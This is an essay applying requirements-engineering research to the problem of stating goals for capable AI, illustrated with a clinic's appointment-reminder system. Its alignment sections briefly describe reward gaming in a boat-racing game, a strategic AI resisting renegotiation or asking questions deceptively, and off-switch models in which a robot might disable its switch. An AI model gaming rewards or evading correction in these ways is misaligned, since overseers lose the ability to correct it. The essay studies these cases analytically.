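# What requirements elicitation research predicts about giving goals to more capable AI

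## Requirements work and the problem of telling an AI what to do

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with finding out what a system should do. The two central roles in its literature are the client, the person or group whose needs the system should serve, and the analyst, the specialist who finds out and records those needs. Practitioners call finding out these needs elicitation, which includes asking, observing, showing examples, and proposing things to see how the client reacts. This work has long been difficult. *Building Formal Requirements Models for Reliable Software* (van Lamsweerde, 2001) describes a 1976 empirical study that had already found requirements to be incomplete, inconsistent and ambiguous across a variety of projects.

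A person who gives a task to an AI system is in the same position as a client in requirements work. They want something but can describe only part of it, and another party has to work out the rest. It is an open question how much of the research on clients and analysts applies to AI, especially when the AI knows the subject better than the person directing it.

The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, defines a "requirement" as a capability that a user needs, a capability that a system must have to satisfy a contract, or the document that records such things (reproduced in Berry, 2004, *Requirements Iceberg*). A supplier can honour the contract and the document and still miss the need. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) therefore limits the word to a condition in the world outside the computer that the client wants the system to bring about or keep. A specification describes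 how the system itself must behave so that the requirements come true. A domain assumption links the two, and is a statement about the world that holds whatever the system does.

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, which condenses definitions from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson's 1997 article "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", sorts requirements, specifications and domain assumptions by grammatical mood. Requirements and specifications are wishes, while domain assumptions are claims of fact, which can be false.

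### How the three fit together

Zave and Jackson's central idea fits on one line:

K, S ⊢ R

K stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows logically from K and S together. (Jackson's article uses E, for environment, in place of K.) The deduction may use nothing else, so if someone needs a further fact about the world to get from S to R, that fact belongs in K, where people can examine it.

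Jackson's lift example shows this relation. The client wants the car to rise to a floor and stop there. The computer can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so the specification has to rely on facts about the machinery. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. The specification therefore requires the computer to run the motor upwards and switch it off when the sensor comes on. The car stops a quarter of an inch short of the floor, which is close enough. If the brakes wear and the car travels 12 inches after the motor stops, the software behaves exactly as before and passes every test against the specification, but the car stops nearly four inches above the floor and passengers have to step down.

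Some requirements cannot be met by any specification. Jackson imagines a client who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can do this, and the client must change the building or drop the requirement. Van Lamsweerde adds that the assumptions and the specification must not contradict each other, because anything can be proved from a contradiction, including that the system works.

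It is harder to decide how far up the chain of purposes a requirement should sit. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. The client wants nobody to enter without paying and everybody who has paid to be able to enter. Jackson and Zave ask whether the requirement is about the turnstile or about the zoo's profits, in which case the developers might recommend free entry or selling the land. They answer that the client decides, and that the analyst must state explicitly which events in the world the requirement concerns. An outsider would also get some details of the client's wishes wrong. The obvious rule, that coins and entries alternate, would annoy a teacher paying for a whole class, so the requirement is only that entries never exceed payments.

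### A clinic that wants fewer missed appointments

The owner of a clinic asks an analyst for "fewer missed appointments", which is the requirement. The analyst specifies software that texts each patient a reminder a day ahead, giving the time and the reason for the visit. The domain assumption is that patients read their texts. Strictly, the domain assumptions (K) must also include that the clinic has the right numbers, that some patients miss appointments because they forget, and that a patient who remembers is able to come. If all of these hold, the requirement follows from the specification.

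A system that reminds patients by text assumes that they read their texts, which may be false. Rodrigues, Poongulali and colleagues (2015), in *The phone reminder is important*, interviewed 16 people in a South Indian trial of reminders to take HIV medication. Each week the system made one automated call and sent one text, a picture of a lamp. The designers had drawn on patients' preferences, run a pilot and trained the participants to open the messages. Participants still rarely looked at them, because the alert was too quiet and many found texts hard to open. The trial, with 631 patients, found no effect on how reliably people took their medication. The unread texts don't fully explain that result, since the patients did take the calls. But the texting part of the system met its specification every week even though the assumption behind it was wrong.

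The assumption that patients read their texts holds well enough elsewhere. NHS England's *Email and text message communications* puts the possible reduction in missed appointments at up to 25%, while the review *Behavioural economic interventions to reduce health care appointment non-attendance* found mixed results for reminders. So whether patients read their texts depends on the clinic, and somebody has to find out for each one.

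van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, warn that first drafts of goals and assumptions tend to be too ideal, and they offer a remedy: negate each assumption and ask how the negation could come about. In their example, a safety system for a nuclear plant, the draft assumed that operators would press an override button only during start-up and cool-down. Negating it produced an operator who presses the button at the wrong moment. The same exercise on the clinic's texts yields shared phones, changed numbers, phones without credit and patients who cannot read the language, all of which Rousaki, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and carer perceptions and experiences of technology-facilitated appointment reminders in healthcare*, found in their review of 45 studies.

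Now suppose the assumption is true. Patients read their texts, attendance rises, and the relation holds as the analyst wrote it. Then a message appears on a patient's locked phone, and a relative reads the name of the disease. The client never asked for messages that keep a diagnosis private on a locked screen. This is an unstated need, a requirement the client has not expressed because it seemed obvious, was hard to put into words (as with much tacit knowledge) or had not occurred to them. Checking K more carefully would not have helped. If anything, people's habit of glancing at phones both makes the reminder work and exposes the patient.

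The need for privacy is real. Privacy concerns appear in 14 of the studies that Rousaki and colleagues reviewed. In a Tanzanian pilot, *Feasibility of SMS to remind pregnant and breastfeeding women living with HIV*, two of 25 women asked to leave because the texts contained the word "medication". NHS England's *Texting, emailing and messaging patients and service users* tells staff to take particular care with anything that might appear on a locked screen.

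Leaving out the diagnosis does not solve the problem either. The lamp in the Indian trial was chosen to be neutral, but it arrived under a sender name that means "health", and one participant deleted each message immediately in case somebody saw the name and asked about it. Patients in a Brazilian study of HIV prevention, *Preparing for the Implementation of Long-Acting Injectable Cabotegravir for HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis*, wanted reminders to state the purpose of the visit but also to be generic enough to reveal nothing. Someone has to decide how much clarity to give up for discretion, and that decision can't be derived from facts about phones.

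Other such needs appear in the English guidance *Screening text message principles*, which tells services to check that a pregnant woman has not lost the pregnancy before they text her about screening. It also recommends a reminder two days ahead, partly so that the clinic can offer a cancelled slot to someone else. The owner may therefore want full consulting rooms, and have said "fewer missed appointments" only because that phrase came to mind first. A clinic could cut its missed appointments by refusing to book the patients who miss the most.

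In engineering, validation means checking that a specification or product meets the client's real needs, rather than that it matches the written text. The clinic's software would pass a check against the text in both stories. Pamela Zave writes that the framework makes it possible to determine exactly what it means to complete requirements engineering successfully, but that is true only relative to the written R. Logic can show that K and S deliver the requirement as written and identify the assumptions that need testing, but it can't show that the list of requirements is complete.

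### Who knows what

Jackson describes the specification as a bridge between people who know the environment and people who know software. Programmers can work from it without thinking about the client's purpose. The client usually supplies most of the knowledge of the domain, the field the system will serve, and the analyst supplies the knowledge of software, though their knowledge always overlaps somewhat. Faßold notes in *Requirements Engineering and Domain Knowledge* that a standard training course expects analysts to familiarise themselves with the client's field, and he asks whether that knowledge helps or gets in the way. Even so, the client normally starts out knowing much more about the domain than the analyst does.

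A more capable AI changes this arrangement because it may know more than the clinic owner about why patients miss appointments and what privacy guidance recommends, as well as how to write the software.

| What someone has to know or hold | Usual software project | Clinic owner with a more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| The domain: how clinics work, why patients stay away | Mostly the client | Possibly the AI |
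| Software: what it can do and how to build it | The analyst and developers | The AI |
| Local facts: these patients, this list of numbers | The client | The owner, unless the AI can look them up |
| Priorities: how much discretion to trade for attendance | The client | The owner |
| Authority to decide | The client | The owner |

Any comparison between software projects and AI use is limited because software clients usually know the field in question, while AI users may not. The mapping study *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025) reports that validation depends heavily on domain knowledge, because judging whether requirements are complete and feasible takes an understanding of the field's constraints and risks. A client who runs a clinic can read the assumption "patients read their texts" and object that half of her patients share a phone. If she reviews an AI's plan for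 a subject she has never studied, she may not notice a false assumption. Findings based on clients catching specialists' mistakes about the client's own field therefore probably overestimate how well AI users would catch an AI's mistakes.

The difference can also help. Before the owner thinks of it, an AI that knows the guidance on patient messages can point out that a reminder may be visible on a locked screen, which an analyst new to medicine might not do. But the AI has to know what the reminder is for, and an owner who types "text everyone the day before" has given it a specification without the requirement behind it. Findings about priorities and local facts should transfer best to AI, since the client holds that knowledge in both settings.

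### Goal specification as an alignment problem

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and goal specification is the part that deals with stating that intention. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, argue that this is a requirements problem. Their examples are King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined machine, which is told to make paperclips and converts the world into them. Both requests are ambiguous or incomplete in ways requirements analysts would recognise. Kaindl and Ferdigg write that formal logic would reduce the ambiguity, though someone must still tie the word "paperclip" to actual paperclips, and they see no general solution for incompleteness. Theories of assistance games and incomplete contracts also start from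 the incompleteness of stated goals. They concede too that even a perfect specification would not help if a malevolent system declined to follow it, so research on elicitation is useful mainly for an AI that is trying to do what its user wants.

### What the evidence can show

The reminder studies illustrate what different kinds of evidence can support. The Indian trial assigned patients at random, so it could show that the whole package had no effect on adherence, but it could not explain why. Sixteen interviews provided reasons but did not show how common those reasons were. Fourteen of 45 studies reported a worry about privacy, but that figure does not measure the share of patients who have it.

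Research on requirements has the same strengths and gaps. A formal relation like K, S ⊢ R establishes what must be true for a system to succeed, but not how often people get it wrong. An experiment that assigns analysts to different ways of asking can isolate the effect of the method, usually on a small invented task where the experimenter already knows the client's needs. A field case can prove that an expert found a need nobody had stated, but not how often this happens, and people tend to write up the successes. Project records show how often requirements changed, though rarely whether better questions would have prevented the changes. Surveys mostly collect opinions about causes. Van Lamsweerde cites one covering more than 8,000 American projects in which half the managers named poor requirements as the major source of failure, but managers have reasons to prefer that explanation to poor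 management.

Tests of AI systems are closer to the case in question, but they go out of date faster. Tests of whether a model asks its user good questions often use a simulated user with a hidden need that the tester wrote down beforehand, so they measure how well the model recovers needs that someone has already put into words. Studies of people handing long tasks to AI show what users do with the models available at the time. Experiments in which non-experts check expert work come closest to the clinic owner's position, but they depend on questions with known answers because the experimenter has to score the checkers. A question such as how much discretion to trade for attendance has no known answer until the owner decides.

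## Why clients leave needs unsaid

The clinic owner never mentioned privacy when she asked for fewer missed appointments. Perhaps she thought it too obvious to mention, or perhaps it never crossed her mind, and an analyst would have to do something different in each case. Sutcliffe and Sawyer (2013), in *Requirements Elicitation*, sort requirements by who knows what:

- A known known is something the client has told the analyst.
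- A known unknown is something the client has not said but the analyst suspects she could, such as how the clinic books appointments today.
- An unknown known is something the client holds and has not passed on, and the analyst has no idea that it exists.
- An unknown unknown is something neither of them has in mind.

The labels come from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, who mentioned every combination except the unknown known. That combination is the important one for requirements work, because the client has the knowledge but it is left out of the specification.

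Sutcliffe and Sawyer describe the classes by whether knowledge is relevant to the system, accessible to the person who holds it, expressible in words, and articulated, meaning the person has said it. Unknown knowns can lack any of the last three properties, so "ask the client" is poor general advice.

### Reasons for silence

Some clients keep quiet on purpose. Goguen and Linde (1993), in *Techniques for Requirements Elicitation*, warn that group sessions mix people of different rank, some of whom will not feel free to voice an unpopular opinion. They also mention two consultants at a large American university who struggled to promote schemes to help students. The consultants concluded that the administration really cared about the faculty's comfort but could not say so, because this contradicted the official mission. That was only their theory, and deliberate silence is hard to confirm from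 outside.

Other clients are willing to tell the analyst a fact but don't realize it matters. An art historian wanted software to help match paintings to painters, using pictures from photo libraries. The analyst asked whether the files were .jpg or .tiff. The historian asked whether this mattered, then said that no digital archive existed.

A client may also know how to do something but be unable to describe it. Goguen and Linde give the example of tying shoelaces, which people learn by being shown and explain very badly. Social scientists use the term "say-do problem" for the gap between what people do and what they say they do. Goguen and Linde advise against asking people to describe activities they don't normally describe, or else against believing the answers.

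Finally, people know things without realizing it. When an office worker turns her head to greet a visitor but leaves her hands on the keyboard, the visitor understands that the conversation will be short. He relies on this cue every day, but would probably never mention it if someone asked him how his office works.

The clinic owner could have an unstated need of every kind:

| Why it goes unsaid | What the clinic owner leaves out | What might bring it out |
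|---|---|---|
| The analyst has not yet asked | Which languages her patients read | Ask |
| She withholds it | She wants attendance figures for each doctor because she plans to let one go | Ask in private, or propose several reports and let her pick one without giving a reason |
| She doesn't see that it matters | Evening appointments are in a paper diary | Ask about particulars, such as the file format of the appointment list |
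| She can't put it into words | Some patients need a phone call instead of a text; she can pick them out but can't give the rule | Observe her going through tomorrow's list |
| She doesn't know she holds it | Her older patients expect a title and surname | Show her a sample text that begins "Hi Margaret" |
| Neither side has thought of it | Someone must read the replies, because a patient may answer a reminder at night by describing chest pain | Propose a scenario, or consult someone outside the conversation |

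These pairings are reasoned guesses, not results from experiments comparing ways of asking. Sutcliffe and Sawyer are more pessimistic about some of them, giving prototypes "limited potential" for bringing out unknown knowns and describing what observation uncovers as serendipitous. The sample text, for instance, works only if it happens to contain the thing she would object to, and watching her go through the list works only if a patient who needs a call is on it that day. For needs that neither side has in mind, they say there is no silver bullet.

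The same need can also fall into a different class with a different analyst. Someone who had worked in clinics would ask about paper diaries in the first ten minutes. So whether a need is "unstated" depends on the particular client and analyst, and on what each assumes about the other.

### Common ground

People leave most things unsaid in any conversation and are usually still understood. When the owner tells her receptionist to "ring the usual ones", the receptionist rings the right patients because both know who the usual ones are. Linguists call this shared understanding common ground. For Sutcliffe and Sawyer, it includes what each party knows about the other, the setting of the conversation, and the conventions and culture both take for granted.

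A speaker decides what to leave out by estimating what the listener already knows. The estimate is good between colleagues, but a doctor can badly misjudge what a programmer knows without either of them noticing, because she has forgotten that her categories ever needed explaining. Goguen and Linde give an example from a political survey. The interviewer asked a man whether he thought of himself as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent "or what". He said he thought of himself as a person, then as a Christian, and then explained that he was a Jehovah's Witness and that his government was God's kingdom. In ordinary conversation they would probably have discussed this, but the survey's rules didn't allow it, and his answer was probably recorded as "other".

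Clients may also approve a plan without realizing that it doesn't meet their needs, so their approval can be weak evidence that it does. In one case, workers who wanted a place to work together approved a plan for an extension jutting out from a long tabletop. Once the carpenters had built it, its angle made it harder to look at documents together than before. Goguen and Linde compare the workers to architects' clients, who approve drawings without understanding the conventions used in them.

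### Misunderstandings in simulated interviews

In *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi studied how such gaps appear in conversation by staging 34 interviews in which people brought ideas for software they wanted. Eleven of the clients were experts in fields such as medicine, agronomy and art history, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari played the analyst in every interview and noted each moment when he could not follow the client or found he had misunderstood them. The notes and recordings yielded 232 such moments.

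In their model, the analyst has to do two things to grasp what a client means. He must find an interpretation of the words, and he must be able to accept it given what he already believes about the system's goals, the earlier requirements, the client's field and the design taking shape in his head:

accessible(k) = interpretable(k) ∧ acceptable(k)

Here k is what the client meant and ∧ means "and". An ambiguity occurs when either condition fails, or when the analyst can read the words as something else. That gives three main kinds of trouble:

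- **Unclarity.** The analyst finds no meaning, or finds one that doesn't fit. A client who wanted to know when the next bus would arrive also wanted to know where it was. The analyst could not see the point until the client explained that she would take another route if the bus was stuck in traffic.
- **Multiple understanding.** Two readings both make sense. A client wanted members of parliament to see what was going on in specific "areas", which could have meant places or topics. It meant places.
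- **Incorrect disambiguation.** The analyst settles on one reading and it is wrong. A mother wanted an automatic baby swing whose movement could change. The analyst assumed she meant its frequency and asked nothing. Only later, when she described sequences of movements, did he learn that she meant its direction.

With the domain experts, the analyst found no meaning in 30% of the fragments, often because he did not know a term, and another 21% clashed with his view of the client's field. With the software engineers, who shared his background, he found no meaning in 24% of the fragments and two plausible readings in another 24%.

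Earlier research on ambiguity had focused on wording in written requirements, such as vague phrases, careless uses of "all", and pronouns with two possible referents. Ferrari and colleagues found some of these problems, but they judged that most of the trouble came from context, especially from what the analyst already believed. One client, describing an app to help with recycling, mentioned the circumstances in which residents would not be fined. The analyst had trouble understanding her because, in his experience, nobody was ever fined for recycling badly. In her town, the bins were inside the apartment buildings and residents did pay fines. A tool that searches for vague words would not have flagged her sentence, because its wording was clear.

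The percentages sort the fragments by their effect on the analyst, not by their cause, so the claim that context outweighed wording rests on the researchers' judgement. The same man acted as analyst, took the notes and helped devise the categories, and the three researchers call their work a vision paper, not a rigorous empirical study. Misreadings that the analyst didn't notice at the time made up 7% of the fragments with domain experts and 1% with engineers, but those figures include only the misreadings that something later in the conversation exposed, because nobody can count the others.

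Still, the misunderstandings the analyst did notice were useful. With domain experts, 96% of them brought out something the client had not said, and with engineers, 91% did. The experts had mostly left out knowledge of the field (61%), and the engineers had mostly left out requirements (59%). Unstated goals were rare in both groups, at 8% for experts and 4% for engineers. The analyst's confusion alerted him to missing information, and a better-informed analyst would have been confused less often. An unfamiliar word like "connoisseurship" made him stop and ask. The riskier words were those he thought he knew, such as "program", which a public administrator used to mean his own office.

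### Whether needs exist before anyone asks

A harder problem is that a client may not have formed the goal yet. In one interview, a physician wanted software to help family doctors recognise skin diseases, and said the aim was to cut unnecessary referrals to dermatologists. A little later he complained that family doctors prescribed the wrong drugs. When the analyst pointed out that this was a different problem, the physician hesitated for ten seconds, then said the main objective was to help family doctors recognise when a condition could be severe. He may have remembered this goal during the pause, but Ferrari and colleagues class it as an unknown unknown, which suggests that he formed it then.

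The field's usual terms, "capture" and "elicitation", presuppose that requirements already exist and are clear, as Bednar and Welch point out in *Contextual Inquiry and Requirements Shaping*. Goguen and Linde reject that assumption, writing that the client has no pre-existing mental model of the desired system. She knows her organisation, the analysts know what the technology can do, and requirements come from combining their knowledge in conversation. Siddiqi (1994), in *Challenging Universal Truths of Requirements Engineering*, reports that Goguen called requirements "emergent" for this reason and dismissed as a myth the idea that there is one best system waiting to be built.

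Psychologists reached a similar position from experiments on choice. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic describes a study that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers chose between a bet that would very probably win 12 chips and one that had a 2-in-12 chance of winning 79. About half chose each. When they then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the other one. This suggests that people don't simply look up a stored preference, since their answers depended on how they were asked.

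In a second example from Slovic's review, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. Similarly, the clinic owner may choose a discreet reminder over a clear one because privacy is the nobler reason, but when asked how many extra missed appointments she would accept for it, she may give a number that implies she prefers the clear one.

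However, Slovic reports that the reversals disappeared in experimental markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. A client's views on something she has dealt with for twenty years are probably firmer than her views on software she is buying for the first time. Simon (2008) found that preferences which shifted while people were making a decision had returned to baseline a week later, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. Simon reads this as a sign that people construct preferences to serve the decision at hand. But the return to baseline also suggests that people had some preferences beforehand, and that a client may change her mind within a week of agreeing to something in a meeting.

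The most direct evidence from requirements work is weaker than it looks. In *How Do Requirements Evolve During Elicitation* (Ferrari, Spoletini and Debnath, 2022), student analysts interviewed a fictional customer about software for a summer camp. The researcher who played the customer had studied about 50 short statements of what the camp wanted, and he improvised when they gave no answer. Each student held two 15-minute interviews and then wrote 50 to 60 statements. The researchers analysed the work of 30 students and found that only 30 to 38% of the statements repeated content from the customer's list. Most of the others added detail to his topics, and 12 to 20% introduced new ones, such as security and privacy, which the customer had not considered.

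The researchers conclude that analysts and clients create requirements together. That may be right, but the students had a quota to fill, and the customer wasn't really running a camp. The design therefore can't distinguish a need the analyst helped him see from one the analyst made up. The same problem affects the next stage, in which the students looked at similar apps and wrote 20 more statements. Of these, 28 to 42% covered topics new to the student who wrote them. Looking outside the conversation clearly produces ideas neither party had raised, but that doesn't show the client needs them. The new statements also focused more on the app's users than on the customer's original ideas.

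These two views imply different standards for a correct specification. If needs exist in advance, the requirement is fixed before the analyst arrives, and a specification is correct if it satisfies that requirement. Two good analysts should then find much the same requirement, and where they differ, at least one has made a mistake. If clients form their needs in conversation, two good analysts can leave the same client with different requirements without either being wrong. We can then judge only how they reached those requirements, by checking whether the client saw the alternatives, understood the trade-offs, and still wants the result a week later.

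The client's approval also becomes weaker evidence, because the specialist helped produce the wish she is approving. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who worried about this in medicine. A doctor who frames the options helps build the patient's preferences, and MacLean wanted doctors to do this consciously and without dominating, though he had no simple rules for how.

Each view is right about a different part of the clinic. The paper diary existed before anyone asked about it, but probably no one had decided how to trade off discretion against attendance until they were asked.

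None of this research concerned AI, so what follows is an inference. An AI that knows medicine and clinics well would understand most of the terms that stopped the analyst in the interviews, and it would think of midnight replies unprompted. It could still make the recycling mistake, where the analyst believed something that was true where they lived but false for the client. Greater domain knowledge should therefore let an AI fill in what any expert would assume. It would still lack the facts and priorities that only this client holds until it asks her, observes her or finds them in her records, and some of her priorities will not exist until she has to choose.

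## Alignment theory on goals that cannot be fully stated

The clinic owner left some of her needs unsaid and had not yet formed others. Alignment researchers had the same difficulty writing down goals for machines, and two of their models resemble elicitation. One treats an instruction to an AI as a contract with gaps in it. The other, the assistance game, treats the person's goal as a fact the AI has to discover by acting, watching and asking.

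### Contracts with gaps

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the person who does it the agent. An ideal contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that such contracts are routinely impossible to write. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, yet neither side means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

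In AI, the reward function takes the place of the contract. It is the formula that scores a system's behaviour in training. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to score well by circling the targets without ever finishing the race.

Some gaps in contracts come from limited foresight or the effort of thinking and drafting. Others arise because a court could not verify a condition, much as a designer may be unable to get a machine to learn one. People also leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. An owner who says "start with reminders and we'll see" may be doing this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them as contract lawyers do.

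Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill them. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she would lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes would knock it over. Lawyers call the missing clause an implied term. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to work out such terms by predicting what a community would condemn.

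An implied term is a kind of unstated need that a specialist can fill in without asking. Privacy on a locked phone screen is a likely example. The method helps less when norms depend on the situation. The boxes might hold equipment for trauma patients, in which case the vase doesn't matter, or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Community norms also don't determine how many missed appointments this owner would accept in exchange for more discreet messages.

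Economists also warn about rewarding only what is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they spend more time on test practice and less on anything the tests miss, so a flat salary can work better. The owner can measure attendance more easily than discretion, but an AI judged only on attendance has a reason to put the diagnosis in the message.

The comparison with contracts is weakest on motive. A human agent has interests of her own, while an AI is supposed to share its designer's goal, so a conflict arises only when the stated goal differs from the intended one. A sufficiently strategic AI might then resist renegotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wonder whether a system's willingness to seek human input could be a sign that its goals match ours, since a misaligned system has more to lose from being overruled. But they note that such a system could ask only where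 it had little to lose. The number of questions an AI asks is therefore a poor guide to whether it can be trusted.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. The human's goal is a parameter, θ, that only she can see. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on θ. The robot therefore has no goal of its own to protect, and it gains from learning hers.

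In one example, an office needs paperclips and staples. A person can make two items in total, and then a robot makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The person values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the robot initially considered every preference equally likely and assumed she was working alone, it would infer that she prefers paperclips, but not how strongly, and make 90 of them, worth 46.8 to her. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot infers that she values them almost equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own work and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

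So a client in this game has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to ask and experiment, although nobody programmed either as an aim. Researchers have also applied the model to problems much larger than toy offices. *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant to help build structures in the video game Minecraft, with about 10^400 possible goals, and the assistant completed roughly 27% of the goal structure itself. Its partner was a simulated human who could see the finished design throughout.

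Clients in requirements work rarely have a finished design in mind. The basic model assumes that the client has a fixed goal, knows what it is, and acts at least roughly in accordance with it, so that her behaviour reveals it. These assumptions fit the clinic's paper diary better than they fit a trade-off the owner settles only when somebody makes her choose.

### What a question is worth

Answering a question takes the user effort, even when the answer is useful to the AI. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents an assistance game in which the AI weighs the value of a question against the burden on the user of reading it, writing a reply or getting the wrong action.

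The clinic owner types "text everyone the day before". For a Monday appointment that could mean Sunday, or it could mean Friday, the last day the clinic was open. The AI gives the likelier reading a probability of p. The right result is worth 10 to her, the wrong one −20, and a question costs 1. If the AI acts at once, it can expect

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

If the client always answers correctly, asking first yields 10 − 1 = 9, which is 30(1 − p) − 1 more than acting without asking. Asking is then better whenever p is below about 0.967, so an AI should ask even when it is 95% sure.

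Suppose she answers correctly only with probability q, whichever reading is right, since she may be replying between patients or may never have thought about Mondays. Her answer helps only if it can change what the AI does. If she contradicts the reading the AI favours, that reading has weight p(1 − q) and the other has weight (1 − p)q. The second weight is larger only if q is greater than p. In that case the AI should follow her answer, and the expected value is 30q − 21. Otherwise the AI will do what it would have done without asking, and it will have lost 1 by asking.

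| AI's confidence, p | Client's reliability, q | Act at once | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 7 | 6 |

At p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, a contradiction from the client lowers the AI's confidence in its original reading to about 0.69, so it still prefers that reading.

These calculations assume that the AI must act on one reading or the other. If it can also do nothing, at a value of 0, an answer that doesn't make it switch readings may still stop it from acting. With a client who is right 80% of the time, asking is worthwhile until the AI's confidence in its reading reaches about 0.77 if it has to act, or about 0.83 if it can do nothing. At 0.9, asking has no value in either case. The gain from allowing the AI to do nothing is modest, but it suggests that a client should make it easy for an AI to come back with the job undone.

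### A confident AI and an unsure client

A confident AI therefore has little reason to consult an unsure client. This is appropriate when the confidence is justified, but the AI chooses based on how likely it thinks it is to be right, while the client's results depend on how likely it actually is. Suppose the AI is 90% confident in its reading of what she wants, but readings of this kind are right only 60% of the time. Acting at once then yields −2 on average, while asking and following her answer would yield 3. The AI expects 7 from acting, so it sees no reason to ask. If forced to ask, it would disregard an answer that contradicted its reading.

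The same result appears in a more general form in work on whether a machine would let people turn it off. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot can act straight away, propose the action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off. If the person always chooses well, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. For a person who sometimes errs, and a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution, the advantage of waiting is

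Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the action, and σ² is the variance of its belief about that value. π′ is how sharply the person's permission responds to the action's real value, averaged over the values the robot thinks possible, and Pr(C) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As σ² approaches zero, the first term vanishes and the robot expects only a loss from being overruled.

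Letting a person switch off a machine is sometimes a loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where they say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. But their formula for when a machine should defer has no separate term for a competent adult who is unsure, so a machine following it would treat an owner who gives poor answers about her own clinic like the toddler.

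Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible about its goal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that a robot too uncertain about what an irrational person wants defers so often that it is no use to her, though one that is too certain has less incentive to let her stop it. The original model also treats the person as the robot's only source of information about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide. An AI with access to the clinic's records and everything published on appointment reminders has many such sources.

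An AI can also be so confident in the wrong goal that a client cannot correct it through her actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to make one of two shapes. At one point, the shape she wants needs the next block at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. She puts it at the side. If the robot assumes she is building as if alone, it updates the probability it gives her real goal from b to at most 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the updated probability is still below one half, so the robot completes the wrong shape. Putting the block on top would have been no better, because her shape needs it at the side. Once the robot is more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal, then, no move she makes can lead to the right shape.

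Their remedy is a robot that reads her moves as deliberate signals. Someone who wanted the other shape could have built on top, so when she builds at the side, the robot can infer which shape she wants. Critics say this approach depends on whether people really act as teachers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that such a robot responds more to the person's cues even if that assumption is wrong, and so leaves her with more control. That seems right for a person who knows which shape she wants. But if she is placing blocks to see what she likes, a robot that treats every block as a message will learn a goal she doesn't have.

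How much this matters depends on the subject of the question. An AI that knows more medicine than the owner is right to trust its own judgment over hers about how long before an appointment a reminder works best. But it should give her answer much more weight than its own guess about whether her reception desk answers the phone on a Friday afternoon, or how much she cares about discretion. If the AI formed a single estimate of her reliability while she was getting the medicine wrong, it would apply that estimate to the matters she knows best too. The arithmetic doesn't show whether real systems make that mistake. Finding out would require testing how AI systems question their users.

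### Goals that move

Researchers have only slightly relaxed the assumption that the human's goal is fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preference differ from round to round, but the sequence of preferences is set before the game begins, so the assistant's actions and questions cannot change what the human will want next. This excludes cases like the physician who changed his main objective when the analyst asked about it.

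*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes two reasons a client's preferences might change, which can look identical from outside. He may have learned what he wanted all along, in which case the AI can aim at the better-informed preference. Or his values may have changed, in which case the later preference is no more informed than the earlier one and there is no obvious reason to favor it.

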